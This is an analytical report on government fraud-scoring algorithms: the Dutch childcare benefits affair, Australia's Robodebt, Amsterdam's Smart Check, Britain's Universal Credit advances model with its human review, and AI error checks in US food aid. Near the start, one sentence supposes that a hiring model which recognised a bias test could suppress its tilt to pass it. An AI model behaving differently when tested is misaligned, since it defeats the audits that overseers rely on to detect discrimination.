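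Someone would have to combine records from different employers, but employers rarely share records with competitors, Workday says its contracts stop it from seeing applicants' personal data, and a model developer may not know which of its customers' requests are job applications. The records would also have to include the trait the model favors or disfavors. Employers may know applicants' sex or race, but they do not know which tool wrote a letter, as Pagan and colleagues note, and they keep no statistics on applicants' attitudes to AI. Even a clear gap between groups in the combined data would not prove that the model caused it, because the groups may differ in experience.

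An investigator with access to the model can avoid several of these problems by submitting the same CV twice and changing only one trait. If the tilt turns 2% of all decisions from passes into rejections, and nothing else varies, about 400 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting it. Random variation in the model's answers would raise that number, though scoring each CV repeatedly can reduce the variation. The investigator still has to guess which trait to change, and a model that recognised the test could suppress the tilt to pass it. Using pooled records of real decisions is slower and the data are messier, but they show how the system treated actual applicants.

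## Fraud scoring of Dutch families and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The Dutch tax authority checked childcare benefit claims with a model that used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input. Anyone who saw the list of inputs could have spotted this bias, whereas an employer's model can disfavour a group for years if nobody thinks to test for the right trait. But the authority kept the model's workings hidden, and parents could not claim the benefit anywhere else.

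The childcare benefits affair drove families into debt and brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The debts came from a harsh recovery policy and the officials who applied it. The algorithm often blamed for the affair did treat foreigners worse, but the crackdown began two years before the algorithm existed.

### How the model picked families

The Dutch childcare benefit, introduced in 2005, pays part of the cost of registered daycare for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96% for families on low incomes and about a third for those on high incomes. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so even honest parents may have to return some money.

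In 2013 the authority introduced a "risk classification model" to find applications likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked, mainly from a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority and from parliamentary papers. The developers compared correct past applications with incorrect ones and chose several dozen risk factors. A new application earned points for each factor it met, and the total was its risk score. Software approved the low-scoring applications automatically, while those with the highest scores went to an official. Part of the model was self-learning and could change the scoring without a programmer being involved.

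Citizenship was one of the factors in the risk score. Suppose officials review every application with ten points or more, and not being Dutch adds two points. If a Dutch parent and a foreign parent each have nine points from other factors, officials review only the foreign parent's application. The Dutch government told Amnesty that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, since a model that gives all foreigners higher scores distinguishes by nationality even if it treats all foreign nationalities alike.

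Officials also searched by nationality without using any score. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, at least 97% of whom had not been part of the alert. Such searches could also have affected the model, because officials find more mistakes in files they check more often, and the model learned from the mistakes they had found.

Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, has published odds ratios for people of foreign descent relative to everyone else. These allow a rough comparison between the model and other parts of the system.

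| Selection or label | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| High score from the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Investigation by CAF, an anti-fraud team | 16.10 | not available |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Entry on the FSV blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The odds of selection are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. If the model selected 2% of other parents, an odds ratio of 8.39 would mean it selected about 15% of parents of foreign descent. The odds ratio is close to "times as likely" only when selection is rare.

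The anti-fraud team, whose staff chose their own targets, had the largest ratio, so human judgement did not safeguard against discrimination here. The citizenship question cannot fully explain the model's ratio, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens. Other inputs that correlate with descent, such as low income, may account for some of it.

### What happened to a flagged family

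When the model selected a family, the authority immediately stopped the family's payments. An official then reviewed the application, but could not see why it had scored so highly, and asked the parents to prove they were entitled to the benefit. Parents who asked what was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer.

This reversed the burden of proof. An agency that wants money back normally has to show that it paid too much, but here the parents had to show that it hadn't, without knowing what the authority doubted. A mother might send payslips and bank statements when the only problem was an unsigned page in her contract with the daycare centre.

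Officials could label a parent a fraudster for any mistake, however small. The authority could take back everything it had paid and end future payments if a signature was missing, or if parents paid their own share of the costs late or only in part.

A family with daycare costs of €15,000 a year and a 96% reimbursement receives €14,400 and must pay the remaining €600 itself. If it pays only €500, a proportionate rule would make it repay about €100, or a small share of the benefit. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it owes the full €14,400, or €43,200 if this happens three years in a row. A rich family with the same daycare bill would owe about €5,000 a year because it had received a smaller benefit, so the rule hit poorer families harder.

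Another rule made these debts harder to repay. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster, and the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority also assumed intent or gross negligence without checking. These parents could not pay in instalments. Amnesty, citing the parliamentary inquiry, reports that the authority used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

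The authority also had a financial reason to be strict, because its fraud detection had to recover enough money to cover its costs. Money it wrongly recovered also counted towards that target.

A case decided by a court in The Hague in November 2026 shows how large the debts could become. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes a mother from whom the authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. It also deducted the debts from her housing and healthcare benefits. In 2017 it seized part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718, and the seizure lasted until 2022. She said she had lost her home twice, which the state did not dispute. The court held the state liable to her three children too, though it called the family's situation exceptional.

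### Separating the model from the rules

If the authority had kept its recovery rules but picked families by lottery, immigrants would no longer have been more likely to face a review, but a family with an unsigned contract would still have owed tens of thousands of euros. Under lenient rules, the biased model would still have discriminated against foreigners by subjecting them to more checks and delays, but the authority would have responded to a missing signature with a letter asking for it.

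So the rules determined how much families suffered, although the model influenced which families did. The suspension of payments also resulted from the rules, since the authority could have kept paying while an official reviewed the file.

The government's own test for deciding who was a victim fits this division. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, lists five signs that the authority was biased against a parent:

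- It stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- It asked for too many documents.
- It ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It did not ask again when information was missing.
- It refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

All five describe how officials handled a file, and none depends on a risk score. The number of recognised victims is therefore not a count of the people the model flagged, and nobody seems to have published that count.

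Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, so a lack of better software doesn't explain why the scandal went on for so long. The press and public took notice in 2018. A parliamentary committee began its inquiry in July 2020 and published *Unprecedented Injustice* that December, and the whole cabinet resigned a month later. The cabinet admitted that the authority had been more likely to investigate parents with foreign or dual nationality.

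### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised parent is due at least €30,000. The formula refunds the parent's loss, then adds 25% of that loss for material damage and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. A parent who wrongly lost €20,000 and whose problems lasted eight years would get €5,000 and €8,000 on top of the refund. About 61% received no more than the minimum, 1,864 received over €90,000, and the average was €40,418.

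The first check was not very reliable. About 14,740 parents whom it had not recognised as victims turned out to be victims in the full assessment, which gave officials more time and let parents tell their own story.

The Dutch government told the senate that these basic payments had reached just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The budget for the whole operation is €11.7 billion, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld*. This budget also covers debt relief, support from local councils and payments to children.

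Most of the remaining work concerns compensation for larger losses, such as a home or a job. More than 20,000 parents had applied for it by June 2026. About 9,000 of them were waiting for a commission that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, as Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) acknowledged. The government therefore asked them to switch to faster routes. One of these, a foundation, was settling about 300 claims a month in September but needed to reach 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. By October it looked likely to miss that date, and Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*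 (2026) reports.

Social services also took children from some affected families into care, and the government promised to reassess all those files. In September 2026 parents learned that the reassessment would not happen for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

The burden of proof has remained an issue in compensating parents. In June the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). If the state could not show that it had written to a parent before stopping the benefit, that could count in the parent's favour, and mailing records now exist. Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. She replied that the records show only that a standard letter went out,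 not whether or how the parent answered. She refused to reopen the assessments, which would be the only way to find out how many parents qualified on this ground alone. This spares parents more uncertainty, but it means that NRC's figure has been neither confirmed nor disproved.

Parents who want an individual calculation of their losses, by contrast, have to show plausibly that the benefit trouble caused the loss, and how large it was, often more than a decade later.

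### Robodebt, a scheme without a learning model

Australia reversed the burden of proof with much simpler software. Its Robodebt scheme, begun in 2015, looked for overpaid welfare going back to 2010–11. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so the average could make it look as if they had earned money while claiming.

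Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half, she earns nothing and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. She is entitled to every payment she receives. But her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to A$175. The system would calculate that she was overpaid A$425 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,525.

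The calculation is right only for people with steady earnings. An expert who examined it for the later public inquiry explains in Austaxpolicy that it works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A yearly total also cannot show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, which the agency needed to know before it could lawfully claim a debt. According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, the system instead left recipients to prove whether a debt existed. They might need payslips from several years earlier.

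The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law. In 2020, the government had settled a class action, cancelled the debts based on averaging and apologised, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

Amnesty wants governments to ban self-learning algorithms from decisions with legal effect. That ban would not have stopped Robodebt, which used simple division instead of a self-learning algorithm. In both Robodebt and the Dutch scheme, an agency treated a doubtful signal as a debt unless the claimant could disprove it.

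### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history when it set out to build a fraud model that would not discriminate. From 2021 it developed Smart Check, which scored welfare applications. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the system combined municipal records such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims into a risk score. A high score marked an application as worth investigating but did not decide the claim, so a flag had less serious consequences than it had for the families in the childcare affair.

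The city followed expert advice on responsible AI and tested the model for bias before using it. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) summarises an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The journalists obtained several versions of the model through a public records request, along with data on how it had scored real applicants.

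In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than those with it. The city then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less.

Invented numbers show how a standard reweighting method works. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 past investigations, and officials found a problem in 240 of 400 cases involving foreigners (60%) and 240 of 600 involving Dutch people (40%). A model trained on these cases may learn to score foreigners as higher risk. The method weights the cases so that each group's rate equals the overall rate of 48%.

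| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, problem found | 240 | 0.80 | 192 |
| Foreign, no problem | 160 | 1.30 | 208 |
| Dutch, problem found | 240 | 1.20 | 288 |
| Dutch, no problem | 360 | 0.87 | 312 |

Nationality no longer predicts a problem in the weighted data. But the method balances only the trait that the developer chose, and only in the old cases. For instance, if foreign applicants are more often men, making the model flag foreigners less often may increase women's share of the people wrongly flagged. Past investigations are also a poor basis for predictions about new applicants if caseworkers chose whom to investigate based on suspicion.

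Smart Check's bias shifted when the city tried the revised model on live applications, where it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the model was neither fair nor effective, so the pilot failed on both of the city's aims. The city abandoned it.

The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, had opposed the project. Moving errors from one group to another does not help people who object to the scoring itself, and this objection seems common. In research described by the Max Planck Society, even a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic rejection of it. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in the design of such systems. Amsterdam's experience suggests that this is of limited use if officials have already decided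 to build the system.

### Did the testing work, or was the idea wrong?

One can read Smart Check as a success for careful testing. The city looked for bias, found it, tried to fix it and tested the fix under real conditions. When the fix failed, the city gave up the project, despite having spent a great deal of time and money on it. The tax authority, by contrast, had not assessed the risks to human rights before using its model, and families suffered the consequences for years.

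The pilot was also necessary, because tests on old cases had suggested that the revised model was ready. But it ran on real applications, so the city investigated some people because of a fault it was still trying to find. Another city government that needed savings, or had promised voters a crackdown, could have seen the same results and carried on.

Others conclude that governments should not build such systems at all. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported. One argument for stopping is that even a good model does little for honest people. If 3% of 10,000 applications contain a serious error and the city can investigate 1,000, random checks would find about 30 errors. A model twice as good at choosing would find 60, but 940 of the 1,000 people investigated would still have made no serious error,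 compared with 970 under random checks.

A city can keep caseworkers' biases from deciding whom to investigate without using a model, by choosing cases at random. Those biases are the usual argument for a model, and the anti-fraud team's odds ratio of 16 makes them a serious concern. Random checks find fewer errors, but they check every group at the same rate and show how common errors are among all applicants. A scoring system should perform much better than random selection before a city accepts the risk of hidden bias. By the city's own measurements, Smart Check fell too far short of that standard to justify keeping it.

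The margin a city should demand also depends on what happens after the model flags someone. If an official rings the applicant, explains the doubt and keeps paying until there is an answer, a false alarm takes up an afternoon. In the childcare affair, a false alarm could lead to a family losing its home, and no realistic improvement in the model's accuracy would have made that acceptable.

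## Britain's benefit-advance model and the value of human review

Dutch officials reviewed families that the benefits model had flagged, and honest parents still ended up deep in debt. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most of the country's benefits, also uses machine learning to look for fraud. Its main assurance to critics is that a member of staff always makes the decision to refuse someone. This review protects claimants only if staff notice and correct the model's mistakes.

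### From request to payment

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment. To cover their bills until then, they can request an advance, a loan of up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions granted 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

Fraudsters took advantage when the department began accepting requests online. In 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, counted about 100,000 suspected false requests in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department added several controls, including a model trained on past claims and fraud referrals, which came into use in 2021–22 (UKAuthority, *NAO raises questions over DWP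 use of machine learning*). The model gives each request a risk score and sends those above a threshold to an employee.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a public fairness assessment, describes how this review works. The employee looks at all the available information and approves or declines the request. The department does not tell the employee the score or that a model chose the request, and it mixes randomly chosen requests into the same workload. Anyone declined can ask again, and the department decides their Universal Credit claim separately.

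The median unflagged request is paid the same day, and the median request that staff approve after a flag is paid the next day. Up to half of the people approved after a flag may have waited longer. A wait of several days matters to someone who asked for a loan because they had run out of money.

Other British fraud checks have led the department to suspend people's benefits, which harms an honest claimant far more than a day's delay to a loan. In January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told Parliament about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits the department had suspended while its Risk Review Team examined their claims. She later obtained a running total of 177,638 suspended claims, of which the department had reinstated 7,221. Currie and Spring (2025) found in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* that by 2023 this team was using data matching, which compares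 records held by different organisations, rather than predictive models.

Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* explains that Housing Benefit has its own, older system, which gives every recipient a risk score. In June 2024 The Guardian reported that this system had wrongly flagged 200,000 people. The story is listed on *Welfare Data Watch*, a campaign page run by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. Two-thirds of the claims the system flagged as high-risk were legitimate. That finding does not apply to the Advances model, for which the department uses different measures.

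### How much fraud the model catches

To test the Advances model, the department compares requests the model flags with a random sample. Staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among the flagged requests. The 2025 assessment does not give either rate, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The department thinks fraud and error cost between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it advanced, or at most 7.5%. If 7.5% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, about 22% of flagged requests would be (2.9 × 7.5%), and nearly four in five would be honest. This estimate treats a share of the money as a share of the requests, but it uses the top of the department's range.

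The direct savings are small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the MPs who examine government spending, the department's top official put them at less than £5 million over three years (Schofield, 2025). Schofield wrote that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model in that time, or about 2,300 a year, from a scheme that pays out 1.4 million advances.

Schofield argued that the department's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud. The department's estimate of fraud in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap, and the department changed several controls in this period, so the estimates cannot show how much the model contributed. The model may also deter fraudsters who learn that their requests will fail, but the department does not check a random sample of advances to measure fraud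 directly.

The model's cost is not public, and the department did not answer when Trendall's colleagues asked whether the savings had exceeded it. Simpler checks might save more. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the department overpaid £62 million in 2025–26 alone because it failed to take account of income from other benefits, although its own records show who receives them. That is more than 12 times what the model saved directly in three years.

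### Who gets flagged

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain the department's fairness analysis from February 2024, the first to become public. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the department found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model flagged and in what staff then decided. The department blacked out which groups fared worse. It had not tested for differences by race, sex, religion or sexual orientation, but wrote that it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" because the safeguards, including human review, covered everyone.

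The 2025 assessment gives figures. In the table, 1 would mean that a group fared the same as the group beside it.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative chance of a flag | Relative chance that staff reject a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
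| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The results for people aged 55 to 65 are the clearest sign of a fault. If the model flagged 20 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and staff rejected a fifth of those, they would approve the other 16. Among people aged 55 to 65, the model would flag 56 of every 1,000, and staff would approve about 50. An older person whose request is in order would then be about three times as likely to face a check as someone aged 35 to 44. With any other starting figures, the ratio would be at least 2.8.

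The department's test is a poor way to judge whether flags are equally accurate across groups, because it compares only the direction of two ratios. It counts a result as good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. The department approved of the model's treatment of couples because they are less likely to be flagged and staff are less likely to reject them. But the model flags couples almost as often as single people, and flags on couples are only a quarter as likely to lead to a rejection. The department listed non-UK nationals as a problem, although flags on their requests lead to rejection about as often as flags on UK nationals' requests.

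Equal accuracy does not settle whether the model treats nationalities fairly either. If staff approve most flagged requests, honest foreigners are checked at a much higher rate than honest Britons. The department replies that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so false requests may resemble those of a group that is no more dishonest than any other. That is plausible, but honest members of the group would still face more checks.

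All these comparisons treat a rejection by staff as proof of fraud, so they are only as reliable as the staff's decisions. If reviewers were too suspicious of foreign documents, for example, they would reject honest people, and the model that flagged those people would appear accurate.

Age was the only legally protected characteristic that the department could test in 2025. Claimants do not have to answer questions about their ethnicity and other characteristics, and fewer than 70% of those flagged had given usable answers. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The department promised to retrain the model, and in July 2026 it sent the Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

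### What the watchdogs concluded in 2026

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain under the Brexit agreements, reached the most favourable verdict. It had heard concerns that the model discriminated by nationality, but closed the matter in August, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The department had satisfied the IMA, partly with classified information, that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage.

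The authority saw evidence that critics have not seen, so its finding deserves weight. But a model can flag foreigners more often without using nationality, for instance if it uses the length of a person's history at a British address. The department's figure for non-UK nationals, 2.27, is hard to reconcile with "no increased risk" unless the authority did not consider an extra check a disadvantage, or EU citizens fare better than other foreigners. The authority published no figures that would settle this.

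The Public Accounts Committee was more critical. It had earlier found that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. In March 2026 it examined the public register where government bodies are supposed to describe their algorithms. The register had 125 entries, and in February only 11 of them mentioned fraud, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*. The committee concluded that departments were doing too little to be open about these systems or to earn public trust.

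The NAO's July 2026 report on the department's accounts does not discuss the model, and its findings on fraud and error across all benefits are not evidence for or against it. Overpayments of Universal Credit fell from 9.7% of spending to 8.5%, mostly because of less fraud over earnings, while mistakes by officials led to £1.1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments.

Trendall found that the department lists the model in the public register but withheld information from 17 fields. The department argues that fraudsters could use the details. This is a good reason to hide the model's inputs and threshold, but a weak reason to hide how many honest people it flags. Currie and Spring studied 51 freedom of information requests about the department's fraud systems and found that the department fully answered seven.

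In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be literally true, since the Advances model sends requests to a reviewer, not an investigator.

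The department is now testing a successor to the Advances model with wider reach. It uses machine learning to choose which existing Universal Credit claims staff should review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21% of such reviews find a payment error. The department says the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, far more than the Advances model, and again promises that staff will make every decision.

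### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, thinks promises of human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, protect officials' discretion or require meaningful human involvement. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise flawed systems by creating a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors blame front-line workers when something goes wrong.

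The 2024 fairness analysis fits Green's argument well. The department had not tested the model for racial bias, and it cited human review as a reason not to worry. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that its form of human oversight works, and submit both claims to public review.

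Evidence from hiring supports his pessimism. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. The CVs were of equal quality, and names and memberships indicated whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Participants had no advice in some rounds and saw recommendations from a simulated AI in others. The AI was either neutral or biased towards one race.

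Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was biased, they chose candidates of the race the AI favoured up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the advice was poor sometimes followed it. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand could make participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against stereotypes about race and status.

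Because the candidates were equally good, following the AI never meant picking a worse one. Participants also had nothing at stake and could not interview anyone. Recruiters might resist advice to hire someone plainly unsuitable, but a biased screen causes much of its harm among candidates who are hard to tell apart. A reviewer who sees only a few of them at a time cannot notice that the advice always favors the same group.

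Experienced staff have done better when they had information that the software lacked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the caller's account, which was not used to calculate the score.

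Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a review of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsen them when the AI was better. Adding a reviewer who is less accurate than the model may therefore make decisions worse.

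Some evidence suggests that British reviewers do more than approve the model's choices. They rejected flagged couples about a quarter as often as flagged single people. If they had rejected flagged requests automatically or at random, the rate would have been the same for every group. So they must be using something that the model lacks or weighs differently, although the figures cannot show whether they use it well.

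The department's decision to hide the score probably helps, because reviewers cannot defer to a number they never see. But a reviewer who doesn't know why a request looked suspicious cannot check that suspicion or ask the claimant about it. Dutch officials didn't know the reason either, and they left parents to prove their innocence. How reviewers handle a file with no clear problem may matter more than whether they see the score.

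### What makes review real

Time is the easiest condition to check. A reviewer who handles 100 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has four and a half minutes for each, which is enough to read a form but not to phone a claimant and wait for a document. Agencies that adopt a model to save staff time will be tempted to cut review time too.

Reviewers also need information the system did not have, such as a payslip, details from a phone call or the applicant's explanation of a gap in their work history. Without it, they can only repeat the model's calculation less consistently. A recruiter who looks again at a CV and its score therefore adds little, but a short conversation with the applicant might reveal that the score was wrong.

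A reviewer with both may still go along with the model if disagreeing is risky. Paying a fraudster is a visible mistake, but wrongly refusing an honest person may go unnoticed if that person gives up. If managers judge staff by the money they save, or require a written defence only when they overrule the model, agreeing with it is the safest choice. Reviewers need the authority to approve a flagged case on their own judgement, and managers who treat wrongful refusals as seriously as missed fraud.

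Human review can protect each honest claimant in the British system because a person sees every flagged request before anyone refuses it. Recruiters who read only the recommended applications cannot protect the other applicants in this way.

An agency can check whether human review works by recording how often reviewers overrule the system, overall and for each group. A rate near zero is a warning that reviewers may be deferring to the system. A high rate is harder to interpret. If staff approve 800 of 1,000 flagged requests, the model may be poor, or the staff may be letting fraud through. To test the staff's decisions, the agency could give a second team a random 100 of the 200 rejected requests without revealing the first decision. If the second team would have paid 20 of them, around 40 of the 200 refusals are doubtful. A similar check on approved requests would estimate how much fraud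 the first team missed. DWP already sends its staff random samples of requests, but its 2025 assessment counted every rejection as correct.

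## AI checks in American food aid and Medicare

Reviewers are more likely to approve a doubtful case if a wrongful refusal costs their employer as much as a wrongful payment. Two American programmes that took up AI checks in 2026 encourage refusals instead. States that make too many mistakes in paying food aid will soon have to cover part of its cost, but wrongly refusing a family does not count as one of those mistakes. In a Medicare pilot, the companies that screen requests for treatment earn money only when they turn one down.

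### What the payment error rate counts

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) helps about 36 million Americans buy food. States decide who qualifies and for how much. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, which came to $95.7 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*. The payment error rate, which is the total of overpayments and underpayments as a share of benefits, was 10.62% that year.

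The Trump administration cites this error rate as evidence of waste and fraud. But most of the errors are unintentional, and the rate misses many common kinds of fraud, such as stealing card details, as an association of state agencies told CBS News. In an unintentional error, a household may forget to report a new job, or a caseworker may miscalculate the household's rent.

Under a tax and spending law that President Trump signed in 2025, most states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of their benefit costs, depending on how high the rate is. The payments begin in October 2027. *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports that nine states have already avoided the payments because their rates were low, and that the others have another year to lower theirs. Based on 2025 rates, 35 states could have to pay.

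A small change in the error rate can therefore save or cost a state a lot of money. A state that pays out $1 billion a year in benefits will owe nothing at 5.9% and at least $50 million at 6%. According to KYUK's *Alaska’s persistently high SNAP payment errors top nation for fourth consecutive year* (2026), Alaska had the country's highest rate, 23%, but may owe nothing until as late as 2030 because Congress gave states with very high rates a delay. The states close to a threshold, rather than those that make the most errors, therefore have the most urgent reason to buy error-checking software.

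### What the states bought

Rebecca Plevin investigated these purchases for Proof News in *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help*. Blake summarises her findings on Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors and inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a case. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. He said it had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 case reads, or about $100 per case. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags cases without errors. A state spokesperson said the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision.

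Nevada spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS. Each month it scores the state's benefit decisions by how likely they are to be wrong and how much money is at stake, and caseworkers review the riskiest ones first. For example, they might review a case with a 30% chance of a $400 error (an expected error of $120) before one with a 60% chance of a $100 error ($60). West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027.

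In a press release, SAS (2026) reported that Nevada's caseworkers had identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. The company put the state's possible penalty at $52 million. If that is 5% of benefits, Nevada pays out about $1.04 billion a year. Even if all of those overpayments would have recurred every month, stopping them would lower the error rate by only about 0.15 percentage points. Nevada hopes that this software and a separate system of continuous income checks will lower it by up to two points. The purchase could still make sense, because $1 million is a small price for even a modest chance of avoiding a $52 million penalty. In its marketing, SAS quotes one of its employees saying that the product had gone from a "nice-to-have" to a "must-have".

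None of these states has published a test of its tool's accuracy. Marketplace, a public radio programme that interviewed Plevin, calls the systems untested. Nevada says its software has not caused any wrongful refusals or delays, but has not explained how it checked. In July the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan asked for records of MiCARA's testing and federal approval. An ACLU lawyer wants to know whether the tool makes more mistakes on applications that are complicated or come from people whose first language isn't English, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

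Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,000 of its fraud findings and found that 93% did not involve fraud. By then, more than 1,000 people had declared bankruptcy. MiCARA is much milder because it flags possible errors to a caseworker instead of sending out accusations.

Florida set aside $4 million for a similar system and signed its contract with the vendor on 11 September. The state's SNAP error rate had already risen from 14.49% to 14.61% over three monthly reports, which cover payments up to May 2026. The software cannot have caused that rise, or the 22% fall in the number of Floridians on SNAP in the year to July, although WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) suggests that the higher error rate shows the effort has backfired.

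AI can also help caseworkers while leaving eligibility decisions to them. Government Executive (2026) describes one such tool, which answers their questions about SNAP rules and cites its sources. A wrong answer could still cost a family money, but the caseworker can check the cited rule.

### Why a wrong refusal costs a state less

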